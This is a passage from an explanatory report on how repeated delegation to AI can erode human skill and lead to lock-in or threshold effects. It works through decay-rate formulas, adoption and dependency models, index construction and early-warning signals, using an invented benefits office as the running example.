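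Two more experiments tried to change how people used AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had participants solve logic puzzles and varied what it cost to ask AI for help. From the first phase to the last, which everyone did unaided, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct answers a minute, people with expensive help by 1.66 and people with cheap help by 1.32. This order fits the idea that easy help displaces practice, but the differences could be due to chance. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) gave users feedback that prompted them to think about how they were using an assistant. They asked it for fewer answers, and later did about as well unaided as people who had never had AI. The Turkish tutor's users also did no better than people without AI. So far, guidance has prevented skill loss more reliably than it has improved skill.

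The customer-support study complicates this account, because the agents who copied the AI most learned most. But they still read the customer's question, sent the suggested reply and saw at once whether it worked, dozens of times a week. The suggestions also reflected the habits of the company's best agents, which newcomers would otherwise have taken months to pick up. A clerk who approves an AI's decision and never hears what happened to the claimant gets none of this. The number of suggestions someone accepts is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will learn. A better predictor is whether they still do the part of the work that exercises the skill.

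Incentives probably matter as well. Contractor and Reyes told students that their performance would affect their pay and that they would have to demonstrate what they had learned. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could. Most workplaces are more like the second experiment. In the invented office, caseworkers have targets for how many claims they decide but not for how much they understand.

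### When a profession stops training people

Cohort comparisons are scarce because few people have yet trained with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors in Poland who had learned colonoscopy with or without AI. Those who had learned with AI did better in their later independent work, but with only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found differences in how cohorts practised that were not explained by established users changing their habits, but its tests can't show that AI caused these differences.

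Hiring figures may give an earlier warning. In the US occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the least exposed it grew by about 10%. The fall was concentrated in work that AI automates and did not appear where AI complements workers. These figures count jobs and don't measure ability, and employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors. But people who never get an entry-level job miss the practice it provides, and tests of existing staff would not reveal the gap until the senior ones retired.

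### Turning a result into a decay rate

To compare losses over different periods, researchers can convert each into a rate. Suppose that unaided skill S shrinks by the same proportion in every month of AI use. After t months it will be

S(t) = S(0) × e^(−βt)

where β is the decay rate and e is about 2.718. The decline is the fraction of skill lost, 1 − S(t)/S(0). Solving for β gives

β = −ln(1 − decline)/time

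In the Polish study, detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so the decline is 6.0/28.4 = 0.211. Over three months,

β = −ln(1 − 0.211)/3 = 0.237/3 = 0.079 per month

At that rate, doctors would lose about 7.6% of their remaining skill each month and half of it in just under nine months.

This estimate of β is very uncertain. If we treat every examination as independent, sampling error alone allows a β from about 0.02 to 0.14. Which length of time to use is also debatable. The midpoints of the two periods are three months apart, but during the second period the doctors had had AI for only 1.5 months on average. Using 1.5 months doubles β to 0.158.

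A bigger problem is that a single before-and-after pair can't show the shape of the curve. If 22.4% is taken as the rate at three months, each of these assumptions fits the data perfectly:

| Assumed course of the loss | Detection after 3 months | Detection after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| It falls once and then stays level | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| It falls by the same proportion each month | 22.4% | 11.0% |
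| It falls by two percentage points each month | 22.4% | 4.4% |

The formula assumes the middle row. If the doctors were merely less attentive on days without AI, the top row is more likely, and a forecast based on β would be badly wrong. One pair of measurements also can't show whether skill returns. That requires measuring it again after the AI is gone, as Pedersen and colleagues did. The invented office could test a random sample of caseworkers before introducing AI and again after 3, 6 and 12 months, and keep testing some of them for several months after removing it.

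β is a net rate, because it combines what people lose through disuse with what they regain through practice. The Polish doctors still performed hundreds of unaided examinations, and doctors who used AI every time might have lost skill faster. The rate depends on the scoring too. In a quiz with four options per question, a fall from 70% to 55% is a decline of 21%. But guessing alone would earn 25%, and measured from there the decline is 33%. Finally, the formula applies only to skill that people once had. The 17% gap in Turkey was between two groups of learners, so it has no decay rate.

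### When losing a skill matters

Losing a skill such as mental arithmetic may do little harm. But people still need a skill that AI has taken over if they use it to check the AI, keep work going when the AI fails, or train others.

Checking is the most demanding of these, because everyone who approves the AI's work has to be able to do it. Evidence about it is also the most limited. Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in debugging, which programmers need to catch an AI's mistakes, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* points out that none of the main studies tested, after a delay, how well people could verify AI output. An office that already plants errors among the AI's proposals could measure this in its own staff by repeating the exercise every few months with equally difficult errors.

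Covering for failures takes fewer people, and the number depends on how much skill they have kept. Suppose 1,800 of the invented office's monthly claims are urgent. Deciding them without AI would take 26 caseworkers at the old rate of 70 cases each, but 40 at a rate of 45.

Training others requires the fewest skilled people, but they are the hardest to replace. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that medical schools and hospitals might withhold AI tools until trainees have basic competence, and then monitor their skills over time. This works only while someone can still teach trainees to work without AI and recognise when they have mastered it.

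## How repeated delegation could lead to a threshold

As people delegate more work to AI, the harm can grow in three ways. It can rise steadily, with each additional case delegated adding about as much harm as the one before. It can jump, with a small increase in delegation doing far more harm than any earlier increase of the same size. Or it can jump and then persist even after delegation returns to its old level. This persistence is called hysteresis, and it means that delegation has to fall below the level at which the jump happened before the harm reverses.

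Suppose the invented benefits office runs a course in deciding claims by hand, but only if at least 10 recruits a year need it. As the office delegates more, the number falls from 30 to 20 and then to 10, and each missing recruit is a small loss. At 9, the course closes and no recruits learn to decide claims by hand. If the course reopened when the number returned to 10, this would be a sharp jump without hysteresis. But the teacher may have left by then, and hiring another may be worthwhile only for 25 recruits. In that case there is hysteresis, because the course would not reopen until the number rose to 25.

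Three mathematical models use feedback loops to explain how a series of small, sensible acts of delegation could produce a jump in reliance on AI. In the first, a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In the second, people delegate more as their own skill falls. In the third, people who use AI draw others in, and human support weakens as more people join them.

### When adoption makes a technology more attractive

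*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes two technologies, A and B, that compete for users. The users arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A technology is worth more to the next user if more people have already chosen it, for instance because their experience has helped to improve it. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. A 1989 version of the paper made the model famous. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of it.

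Suppose the users are benefits offices, A is deciding claims with AI and B is deciding them by hand. One office prefers B by 10 units, and gains 0.5 units for each earlier adopter of whichever technology it picks. It will choose A if

0.5 × (adopters of A − adopters of B) > 10

which means that A's lead must exceed 20. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule, which is to divide the strength of the user's preference by the gain per adopter.

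Until one technology is that far ahead, every office follows its own taste, and the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the score in a coin-tossing game. If the offices that prefer A feel just as strongly, B also needs a lead of more than 20 to win them over. Sooner or later one technology gets there, and from then on everyone chooses it. Nobody can tell in advance which one it will be. By the standard formulas for such games, it takes an average of 441 arrivals from an even start, and a technology that is 10 ahead has about a 74% chance of winning. (This assumes that an office with no preference either way follows its original taste.)

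A lead of 20 is therefore a threshold, and the further A gets beyond it, the larger the subsidy needed to get offices to choose B again. When A is 30 ahead, an office that naturally prefers B would need a subsidy of just over 5 units to choose it. At 100 ahead, it would need just over 40. Arthur notes that small subsidies will not re-establish the losing technology, while large ones can drive out the winner instead.

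This result depends on returns that keep rising. If the benefit of other people's choices stopped growing at 7.5 units, after 15 adopters, an office that preferred B by 10 would never switch. Arthur accepts that both technologies can share the market when returns level off. The model also has each user choose only once, whereas a caseworker decides many times a day whether to ask the AI, so it fits the purchase of a case-management system better than everyday delegation.

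Outcomes like these are path-dependent, meaning they depend on past events as well as present conditions. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert gives the example of railway track. The engineer George Stephenson built early railways with rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart because he had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. Engineers have usually favoured a broader width, but new lines had to connect to old ones, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width.

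### Could someone have prevented the lock-in?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, agree that past choices persist, but doubt that people often get stuck with a worse technology when a better one is within reach. A past choice may persist and do no harm, or it may turn out to be a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. They count path dependence as a market failure only if people knew of a better option, could feasibly have reached it and still missed it.

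Their main target is a version of Arthur's model in which all users have the same tastes. These are some of its payoffs:

| Number of previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first user chooses A because it gives them 10, while B would give them 4. Every later user does the same, because A keeps improving while B, which has no users, stays at 4. After 90 adoptions, the next user gets 19 from A but could have had 31 from B if all the earlier users had chosen B.

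Liebowitz and Margolis reply that anyone who could foresee these payoffs would have a reason to act. The owner of B could pay early users to choose it. On the table's figures, the owner would pay 6 units to each of the first ten users and 3 to each of the next ten, or 90 in total. After that, B would match A without a subsidy. Later users would gain so much from B that the owner could recover the 90 units from them.

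They also show that an early lead can disappear, even in a case that people often cite as lock-in to an inferior video format, the victory of VHS over Betamax. Sony's Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, which could record for longer, overtook it within months of its launch there.

This objection works well against provider lock-in. A rival AI supplier owns its product, so it can afford to pay for a customer's move if it expects to earn the money back. The objection works less well against technology lock-in, because nobody owns the ability to decide claims by hand. An office that spends money to maintain the skill may lose its trained staff to another office. AI's owners, by contrast, have good reason to subsidise its early use.

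The objection also holds only if people can foresee the payoffs. Puffert answers that in the cases that interest economists, they typically could not, as is common with new technologies. Liebowitz and Margolis would class such cases as unavoidable mistakes. The market may not be at fault for them, but they are still a problem for an office that wants to avoid lock-in, because they can be very expensive to reverse.

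### When unchecked delegation lowers quality

More use does not always make AI more valuable. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to people who accept AI output with little or no checking. The benefit to each of them is

U = P(n)/C + r × n

where n is the number of people who delegate in this way, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort required and r is the gain from working as others do. Quality falls once n passes a critical level, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them.

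Hila gives no numbers, so suppose that C is 4, r is 0.2, and quality starts at 80 and falls by 0.4 for each person who delegates. The benefit is 80/4 = 20 when nobody else delegates. When 100 people do, quality falls to 40, but the benefit rises to 40/4 + 0.2 × 100 = 30. Each new delegator adds 0.2 to the benefit by making it easier to work together and subtracts only 0.1 by lowering quality. Quality would have to fall more than twice as fast for delegation to become less attractive as it spreads.

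Hila describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if everyone checked, but each person does better by not checking, whatever the others do. In the invented office, a caseworker who reads every file would look slow beside colleagues who approve proposals after forty seconds. Hila thinks a minority who care about accuracy could stop delegation from taking over completely, and that delegation could become unstable if errors multiplied.

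The paper is purely theoretical. Its critical level is the point where quality begins to decline. That decline could be gradual, so the equation does not by itself predict a jump.

### How skill and delegation affect each other

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of skill directly. Their first equation gives the speed at which skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

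H is unaided skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the delegation rate. The last term, βHD, represents forgetting, and everything before it represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, which are a fraction 1 − D of the total. They learn faster when they have more skill to build on (H + ε) and more slowly as they approach mastery (1 − H). The small number ε, usually 0.01, allows someone with no skill to start learning. People forget more when they have more skill to lose and when they delegate more. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting.

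The second equation gives the speed at which delegation changes:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more if the AI is better than they are and less if it is worse, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The second term is social pressure, which has strength δ and grows with the population's average delegation rate, D̄. The factor D(1 − D) slows the change when almost nobody or almost everybody delegates.

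What happens to skill if the delegation rate stays fixed? The following figures are calculations from the first equation, and Park and colleagues do not report them. If ε is close to zero, skill settles where learning balances forgetting:

α(1 − H)(1 − D) = βD

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

Park and colleagues estimated α = 0.013 and β = 0.004 from school mathematics scores and internet use in 15 countries. With these values, long-run skill is as follows:

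| Delegation rate | Long-run skill |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 |
| about 0.76 | 0 |

Raising the delegation rate from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers skill by about 0.04, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers skill by about 0.26, six times as much. The later increase has a larger effect because it removes a quarter of people's remaining practice, whereas the earlier one removes a ninth. Skill falls to zero when the delegation rate D reaches α/(α + β), about 0.76.

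Equal increases in delegation therefore reduce skill by unequal amounts, but the decline is continuous. As long as ε is above zero, skill recovers along the same curve if delegation falls. A fixed delegation rate produces neither a jump in skill nor hysteresis.

### Where the jump comes from

In the second equation, skill also affects delegation. If there is no social pressure and K is 0.85, people delegate more whenever their skill is below 0.85 and less whenever it is above. With the same α and β, long-run skill equals 0.85 at a delegation rate of about 0.33.

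Two offices whose skill has settled at its long-run level can move to opposite extremes even if their delegation rates differ by only 0.02. At a rate of 0.32, staff are slightly better than the AI, so they delegate less, get more practice and improve further, until they delegate nothing. At a rate of 0.34, staff are slightly worse than the AI, so they delegate more and lose more skill, until they delegate everything and can do nothing unaided.

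In this calculation, the threshold falls as AI improves, to a delegation rate of about 0.14 when K is 0.95 and to zero when K is 1. An office could therefore cross the threshold without changing how much it delegates, because its supplier released a better model. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

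Delegation also shows hysteresis. Once staff have lost nearly all their skill, even a poor AI is better than they are, so they would still have a reason to delegate if the AI's capability, K, fell from 0.85 to 0.50. Someone would have to keep delegation low until the staff's skill exceeded K.

### The reported threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues report a threshold in K from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation, social pressure and an AI that was unavailable 5% of the time. They ran it 50 times for each value of K. Average skill at the end stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The decline was steepest near K = 0.85, where an improvement of 0.01 in the AI reduced average skill by about 0.12. When they varied the other settings, the steepest point ranged from about K = 0.82 to 0.92.

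In the equations alone, the state in which people are fully skilled and delegate nothing becomes unstable only at K = 1, because below that the AI is worse than they are. Park and colleagues explain that random variation in the simulation pushes people into dependency at a lower K. Initial skill probably matters too. The simulated people begin with a skill of about 0.8, so an AI with a capability of 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step. If they began with more skill, the threshold might be higher.

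To estimate K for real systems, Park and colleagues divide AI scores by expert scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average ratio is 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If these figures are taken literally, AI reached the threshold more than three years ago, and current models are well beyond it. Park and colleagues treat the figures as upper bounds because benchmarks may overstate how competent AI is in practice. Exam scores also omit many of the factors that affect whether people delegate, such as whether the law requires a person to decide or whether the AI can open the file.

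Like Ibrahim and colleagues, Park and colleagues think calculators do little harm partly because they replace such a narrow skill. They call the range of skills a tool affects its scope, which is a setting in their simulations but does not appear in either equation. They also tested the common argument that people can spend the time they save on something else. In a version with two skills, people who spent all the time they saved on one skill practicing the other became slightly more capable on average, but only while AI was good at one skill and poor at the other. Both skills collapsed once AI was good at both.

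### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues argue that people who lose a skill completely will find it almost impossible to regain. They estimate the recovery time at about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01, and conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. If people stop delegating altogether, D is zero and the equation becomes

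dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Solving it gives the time needed to get from no skill to half of full skill:

t = ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) / (α(1 + ε))

When ε is 0.01, this is about 4.6/α, less than a twentieth of the stated time. The longer figure comes from treating learning as if it continued at its slow initial speed, but in the equation people learn faster as their skill grows. With the paper's baseline value of α = 0.05, recovery to half skill takes about 92 time units. The supplement gives about 2,000, although the paper's own sensitivity analysis gives 77.8, which is close to 92.

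Recovery time also depends only weakly on ε, which stands for the training programmes, documents and apprenticeships that let people start again. Reducing ε to a hundredth of its value would only roughly double the recovery time. But if ε were zero, recovery would never begin, as in a profession where nobody could teach the skill and no usable record of it survived.

How many years recovery takes depends on α, and the fitted value of α is hard to believe. The school data cover two decades, so 0.013 is presumably a yearly rate, and recovery to half skill would take about 350 years. But children learn mathematics from almost nothing in about ten years, so the value cannot describe how fast a person learns, though it may describe how slowly national averages change. The claim about a decade of delegation has a similar problem. With β at 0.004 a year, ten years of complete delegation would reduce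 people's skill by only about 4%, so there would be little to recover.

Continued delegation keeps people in the trap. When D is 1, nobody practises, so nobody learns, and people have no reason to stop delegating because the AI is more capable than they are. Skill would return if AI became unavailable, or if an employer banned it for long enough, but it is hard to persuade people to work for months or years without a tool that does the job better than they can.

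Park and colleagues compare the loss of skills to the loss of genes in bacteria that live inside insects. These bacteria have shed most of their genes because the host does what those genes once did. The comparison is weakest on reversibility, because the bacteria have almost no way to regain a lost gene, while people can relearn a lost skill as long as some teachers or records survive.

Park and colleagues write that existing data support the rates of decay but not the jump or the trap, and they call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". The same caution applies to their simulations of compulsory practice. They propose testing whether skill falls abruptly as AI improves, and whether people who lose access to AI regain their skill more slowly than they lost it.

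### When reliance spreads from person to person

*Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* (Wang, 2026) models reliance on AI as spreading through a population like an infection. The model covers the use of chatbots for advice, reassurance and emotional support. It divides people into those who rely mainly on other people, casual AI users, and heavy users for whom AI has become the main source of support. Wang calls the heavy users dependent, but the model does not measure what they would lose if AI were withdrawn.

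People start using AI because others around them do. Some casual users stop, while others become heavy users. The strength of human ties, R, runs from 0 to 1. When R is low, people take up AI faster and heavy users find it harder to stop. AI use in turn lowers R, and heavy use lowers it more than casual use does.

The invasion number is the average number of new casual users that one casual user brings in, including any time that person later spends as a heavy user, when almost everyone else still relies on people. If it is below 1, a small group of users dies out. If it is above 1, the group grows. For a given strength of ties, it equals

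Λ × (1/(κ + δ) + κ/(κ + δ) × 1/Γ)

Λ is the rate at which each user brings in others, κ the rate at which casual users become heavy users, δ the rate at which casual users stop, and Γ the rate at which heavy users stop. (δ means something different in Park and colleagues' model.) The first term in the brackets is the average time someone spends as a casual user. The second is the chance of becoming a heavy user multiplied by the average time spent as one.

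In Wang's model, Λ = β0 + β1(1 − R) and Γ = γ0 + γ1R. Take, as an illustration, β0 = 0.2, β1 = 0.2, κ = 0.1, δ = 0.3, γ0 = 0.05 and γ1 = 0.15:

| | Human ties intact (R = 1) | Human ties gone (R = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of bringing in others | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time as a casual user | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of becoming a heavy user | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average time as a heavy user | 5 | 20 |
| Invasion number | 0.2 × (2.5 + 0.25 × 5) = 0.75 | 0.4 × (2.5 + 0.25 × 20) = 3 |

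While ties are intact, each user in this example brings in only 0.75 others, so AI use that starts with a few people dies out. If many people start using AI at about the same time, ties weaken and the invasion number rises, passing 1 when ties fall below about 0.76 of full strength. A large group can therefore weaken human support enough to keep itself going, so a stable state of high reliance can exist even though the invasion number is below 1 when measured with ties intact.

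Such a trap is possible, but not guaranteed, when the invasion number is below 1 with ties intact and above 1 without them. AI use must also erode ties much faster than human contact rebuilds them. If casual use does half as much damage as heavy use, Wang's equations produce a trap in this example only when the erosion rate is more than about 3.8 times the rebuilding rate. At five times the rebuilding rate, the population can settle with about half of its members using AI and ties at a fifth of full strength. The boundary between recovery and the trap then passes through a state in which about 15% of members use AI and ties are at about 62% of full strength.

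Wang also considers a different set of values, for which the invasion number is 0.85 with ties intact and 13.4 with ties gone. With these values, the population has a stable state in which 75% of people use AI, 48% are heavy users and ties are at 0.29. A sudden release of highly personalised, flattering AI or a local collapse of human support could push a population into this state.

Wang also varies the baseline rate at which users bring in others and finds hysteresis. A population with no AI use remains stable until the invasion number reaches 1. Above 1, even a few users are enough to tip it into high reliance. Lowering the number to 0.95 does not reverse this, because the high-reliance state disappears only below about 0.69. Between 0.69 and 1, two populations with identical rates can behave quite differently depending on their history.

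Contact with neighbours can also cause a jump in a group that would not tip alone. Wang simulates 30 groups in two communities, each with an invasion number of 0.85. If the groups have no contact, a small cluster of users in one of them dies out. With moderate contact, the invasion number for the whole network is 1.13, and the same cluster spreads until high reliance is nearly uniform. No trap can form if the invasion number is below 1 even when ties are gone, because every population then eventually returns to human support.

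Wang chose these values to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. Evidence for the feedback is limited. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which Wang cites, people who used a chatbot more were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

The same feedback could operate at work. In the invented office, new caseworkers used to take hard claims to experienced colleagues. If they ask the AI instead, those colleagues may stop setting time aside for questions, which gives the next recruit more reason to ask the AI. To learn whether this could become a trap, the office would have to measure how quickly this help disappears when people stop asking for it and how quickly it returns when they start again.

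## Combining the measures and looking for a threshold in the data

The four readings for the invented benefits office are a usage share of 0.80, a delegation rate of 0.50, lost capacity equal to 25% of its current output, and a recovery time of nine months. Suppose a director who oversees 50 such offices wants one number for each, to see which need help, and also wants to know whether any is close to a threshold. The director can calculate one number from the four readings, but the result depends heavily on how they are combined. Looking for a threshold requires repeated measurements over time.

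### An average, a product and a weakest-link rule

The readings have different units, so the director must first put them on one scale. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that compare countries, calls this step normalisation. Three of the office's readings are already fractions. The fourth is a recovery time, which the director can divide by a time chosen as the worst possible, such as 12 months. Nine months then becomes 0.75, and anything over 12 months is set to 1.

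Suppose that over the next year the office cuts its usage share to 0.60 and its delegation rate to 0.40. In the same year, the last person who could teach the caseworkers to do the work by hand retires without leaving usable notes, so the caseworkers could never get back to their old level.

| Invented office | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Usage share | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Delegation rate | 0.50 | 0.40 |
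| Capacity lost | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recovery time (12 months or more = 1) | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Average of the four | 0.575 | 0.563 |
| Product of the four | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Weakest link (the worst of the four) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The average and the product both fall, which would suggest that the office has become safer, but its loss of skill is now permanent. Both rules let an improvement in one reading offset a worsening in another, which the handbook calls compensability. Only the weakest-link rule reflects the change, but it ignores every reading except the worst. This year that is the usage share, so recovery time could have risen from one month to nine without affecting the score.

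Multiplying the readings fails here because high readings are bad. If the director instead multiplies what the office has left (1 minus each reading), the result is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.019 this year and zero next year, because one factor is zero. The handbook recommends geometric aggregation, which also multiplies the scores, for builders who want to limit compensation, but this works as intended only when a low score means a weakness.

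### Checking how much the index depends on its weights

A plain average gives each reading a quarter of the weight. According to the OECD handbook, all weights, including equal ones, are "essentially value judgements". Equal weighting can also count the same thing twice. Every case the office delegates is also a case in which it uses AI, so the usage share and the delegation rate overlap, and together they make up half of the average. If the director treats them as one dimension and gives each of the resulting three dimensions a third of the weight, the index rises from 0.55 to 0.58 instead of falling.

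The scale for recovery time matters just as much. If the worst possible time is set at 36 months instead of 12, this year's nine months scores 0.25, and the plain average rises from 0.45 to 0.56. The percentage of capacity lost also depends on the baseline, because 2,500 cases are 25% of the office's current output but 36% of what it could do before it had AI.

The handbook suggests repeating the calculation with different indicators, scales, weights and rules. One method is to draw each weight at random between 0 and 1, rescale the weights to add up to 1, and repeat this thousands of times. With the 12-month scale, about 40% of these draws show the office getting worse and 60% show it improving. An index whose direction depends this much on the weights should not be used to decide which offices get help.

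### One index or a small table?

Four readings from each of 50 offices make 200 numbers, and few ministers or journalists will read them. This is the main argument for a single index. The handbook notes that an index is easier to interpret than a set of separate indicators, makes progress easy to follow over time and helps the public hold officials to account. But it also warns that an index can "disguise serious failings" and make it harder to work out what to fix. Managers can also choose the easiest way to improve their score. In the invented office, telling caseworkers not to use AI for simple renewals would lower the usage share within a week, whereas rebuilding a training course would take years.

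A table of four rows avoids most of these problems:

| Measure | Reading in the invented office | What a worse reading would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 9 months | Going back takes longer or is no longer possible |
| Capacity lost | 2,500 cases a month | More claimants wait if the AI fails |
| Delegation rate | 0.50 | Fewer decisions get an independent check |
| Usage share | 0.80 | A failure interrupts more of the work |

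Recovery time should come first because technology lock-in depends on whether going back is feasible, and recovery time is the only one of the four measures that tests this directly. It also takes the longest to measure, so the table should give a range and the date of the last drill. A director who needs a ranking can sort the 50 offices by recovery time and then look at the other columns. If the ministry insists on an index, it can publish one with the four readings listed below it.

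### Why recovery slows near some thresholds

A series of readings over many months might show whether a threshold is near, but readings from a single month cannot. Many systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach certain kinds of threshold, a pattern known as critical slowing down. A common analogy is a ball in a valley. Far from the threshold, the sides are steep and a nudged ball soon rolls back. As the system nears the threshold, the valley flattens and the ball takes longer to return, until at the threshold nothing pulls it back.

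Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain how this shows up in ordinary data. Suppose that each month a random sample of caseworkers in the invented office decides a day's cases without AI, and the office records the average. A wave of flu or a change in the disability rules pushes the figure below its usual level. If the gap then closes at a recovery rate of λ per month,

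gap after t months = first gap × e^(−λt)

From one monthly reading to the next, a fraction e^(−λ) of the gap remains. If new shocks arrive at random, that fraction is also the correlation between successive readings. (Scheffer and colleagues write λ as a negative number, so their formula has no minus sign.) The readings also spread more widely, because old shocks have not faded when new ones arrive. If the monthly shocks have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the readings is

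σ² / (1 − e^(−2λ))

| Recovery rate λ, per month | Correlation between monthly readings | Time to close 95% of a gap | Standard deviation of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 6 months | 1.3σ |
| 0.33 | 0.72 | 9 months | 1.4σ |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 30 months | 2.3σ |

The middle row matches the invented office if recovery means closing 95% of the gap. A move towards the bottom row over several years would be a warning sign.

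### Measuring the recovery rate with drills

The office doesn't have to wait for chance shocks. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the most direct indicator is the speed of recovery after a small test shock, which can be too small to risk pushing the system over the threshold. A withdrawal drill with one team is such a shock, and two measurements are enough for an estimate:

λ = ln(first gap / later gap) / months between them

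When the team in the invented office loses AI, each member decides 45 cases a month, 25 below the old rate of 70. If they reach 61 after three months, the gap is 9 and λ = ln(25/9)/3 = 0.34. Suppose that in the next year's drill they start at 45 again but reach only 55 after three months. Then λ = ln(25/15)/3 = 0.17, and recovery would take about 18 months instead of nine. Because the initial drop is the same in both years, measuring it alone would not reveal the slower recovery.

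The AI stays off in this drill, so λ measures how fast people relearn. Critical slowing down concerns recovery under normal conditions, with the AI available, and that rate can behave differently from λ. In Park and colleagues' equations, people without AI regain skill at a rate that does not depend on how capable the AI was. With the AI on, a small temporary rise in delegation among skilled people fades at a rate proportional to 1 − K, where K is the AI's capability, so it fades five times more slowly at K = 0.9 than at K = 0.5. The office should therefore also track how quickly its delegation rate returns to normal after busy months, when caseworkers approve more proposals without checking them. If this used to take weeks and now takes most of a year, the tendency to return to checking has weakened.

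Park and colleagues suggest monitoring skill for signs of slowing down, but in their own model the warning would be faint. Their simulated collapse is already under way at K = 0.85. Between K = 0.80 and K = 0.85, 1 − K falls from 0.20 to 0.15, so recovery slows by only a quarter.

### How well the warning signs have worked elsewhere

The closest parallel to repeated drills is a laboratory experiment with cyanobacteria, microbes that need light but are harmed by too much of it. Above a critical light level, the population collapses. *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* reports that, over a wide range of conditions, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances as the light approached that level. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a test on a whole lake. Researchers added predatory fish over three years to destabilise the food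 web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after it had begun to reorganise.

Scheffer and colleagues also describe an analysis of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, all of which followed a significant rise in the correlation between successive readings. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose cases in which an abrupt change had happened, so the analysis can't show how often the same signal appears without one.

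Honeybee colonies provide a test of whether slowing recovery predicts collapse, because some colonies collapse and others survive. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, showed that recovery should slow before a collapse in standard colony models, then examined temperature records from real hives. They found trends that looked like slowing down, but these did little to distinguish colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, though still not well. Proverbio and colleagues separate three questions that people often confuse: whether a system can have this kind of threshold, whether the available data can reveal the signal, and whether the signal predicts what happens next. For AI reliance, models tentatively suggest that such a threshold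 is possible, but nobody has yet answered the other two questions.

Even a real slowdown doesn't prove that a jump is coming. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, simulated vegetation under increasing grazing. By changing one setting, they made the vegetation collapse abruptly with hysteresis, decline sharply but continuously, or decline gradually. Correlation and variance rose in all three cases, though less steeply in the gradual one. Slowing down indicates that a system is becoming more sensitive to shocks, which an office would want to know, but the signal doesn't show whether the change will be abrupt or reversible.

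Another approach is to look for the jumps themselves instead of warning signs. In 2020, ecologists pooled 36 meta-analyses of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser or changes in land use, which together covered 4,601 measured effects. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure increased. Only three showed a pattern consistent with a new kind of response above some level of pressure, and none showed responses falling into two separate groups, as they would if ecosystems flipped between two states.

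The same ecologists simulated data with thresholds and found that moderate random variation was enough to hide them. Critics replied that the evidence for thresholds in particular ecosystems is still good, and that pooling data blurs thresholds that lie at different levels in different places. The same blurring could happen with AI. Suppose that 40 benefits offices each suffer a sudden collapse in skill, one at a delegation rate of 0.41, the next at 0.42, and so on up to 0.80. Average skill across the 40 would decline smoothly as delegation rose, so national statistics could show a gradual decline even though skill collapsed suddenly in every office. Researchers therefore need to follow individual offices.

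### A social threshold in the laboratory

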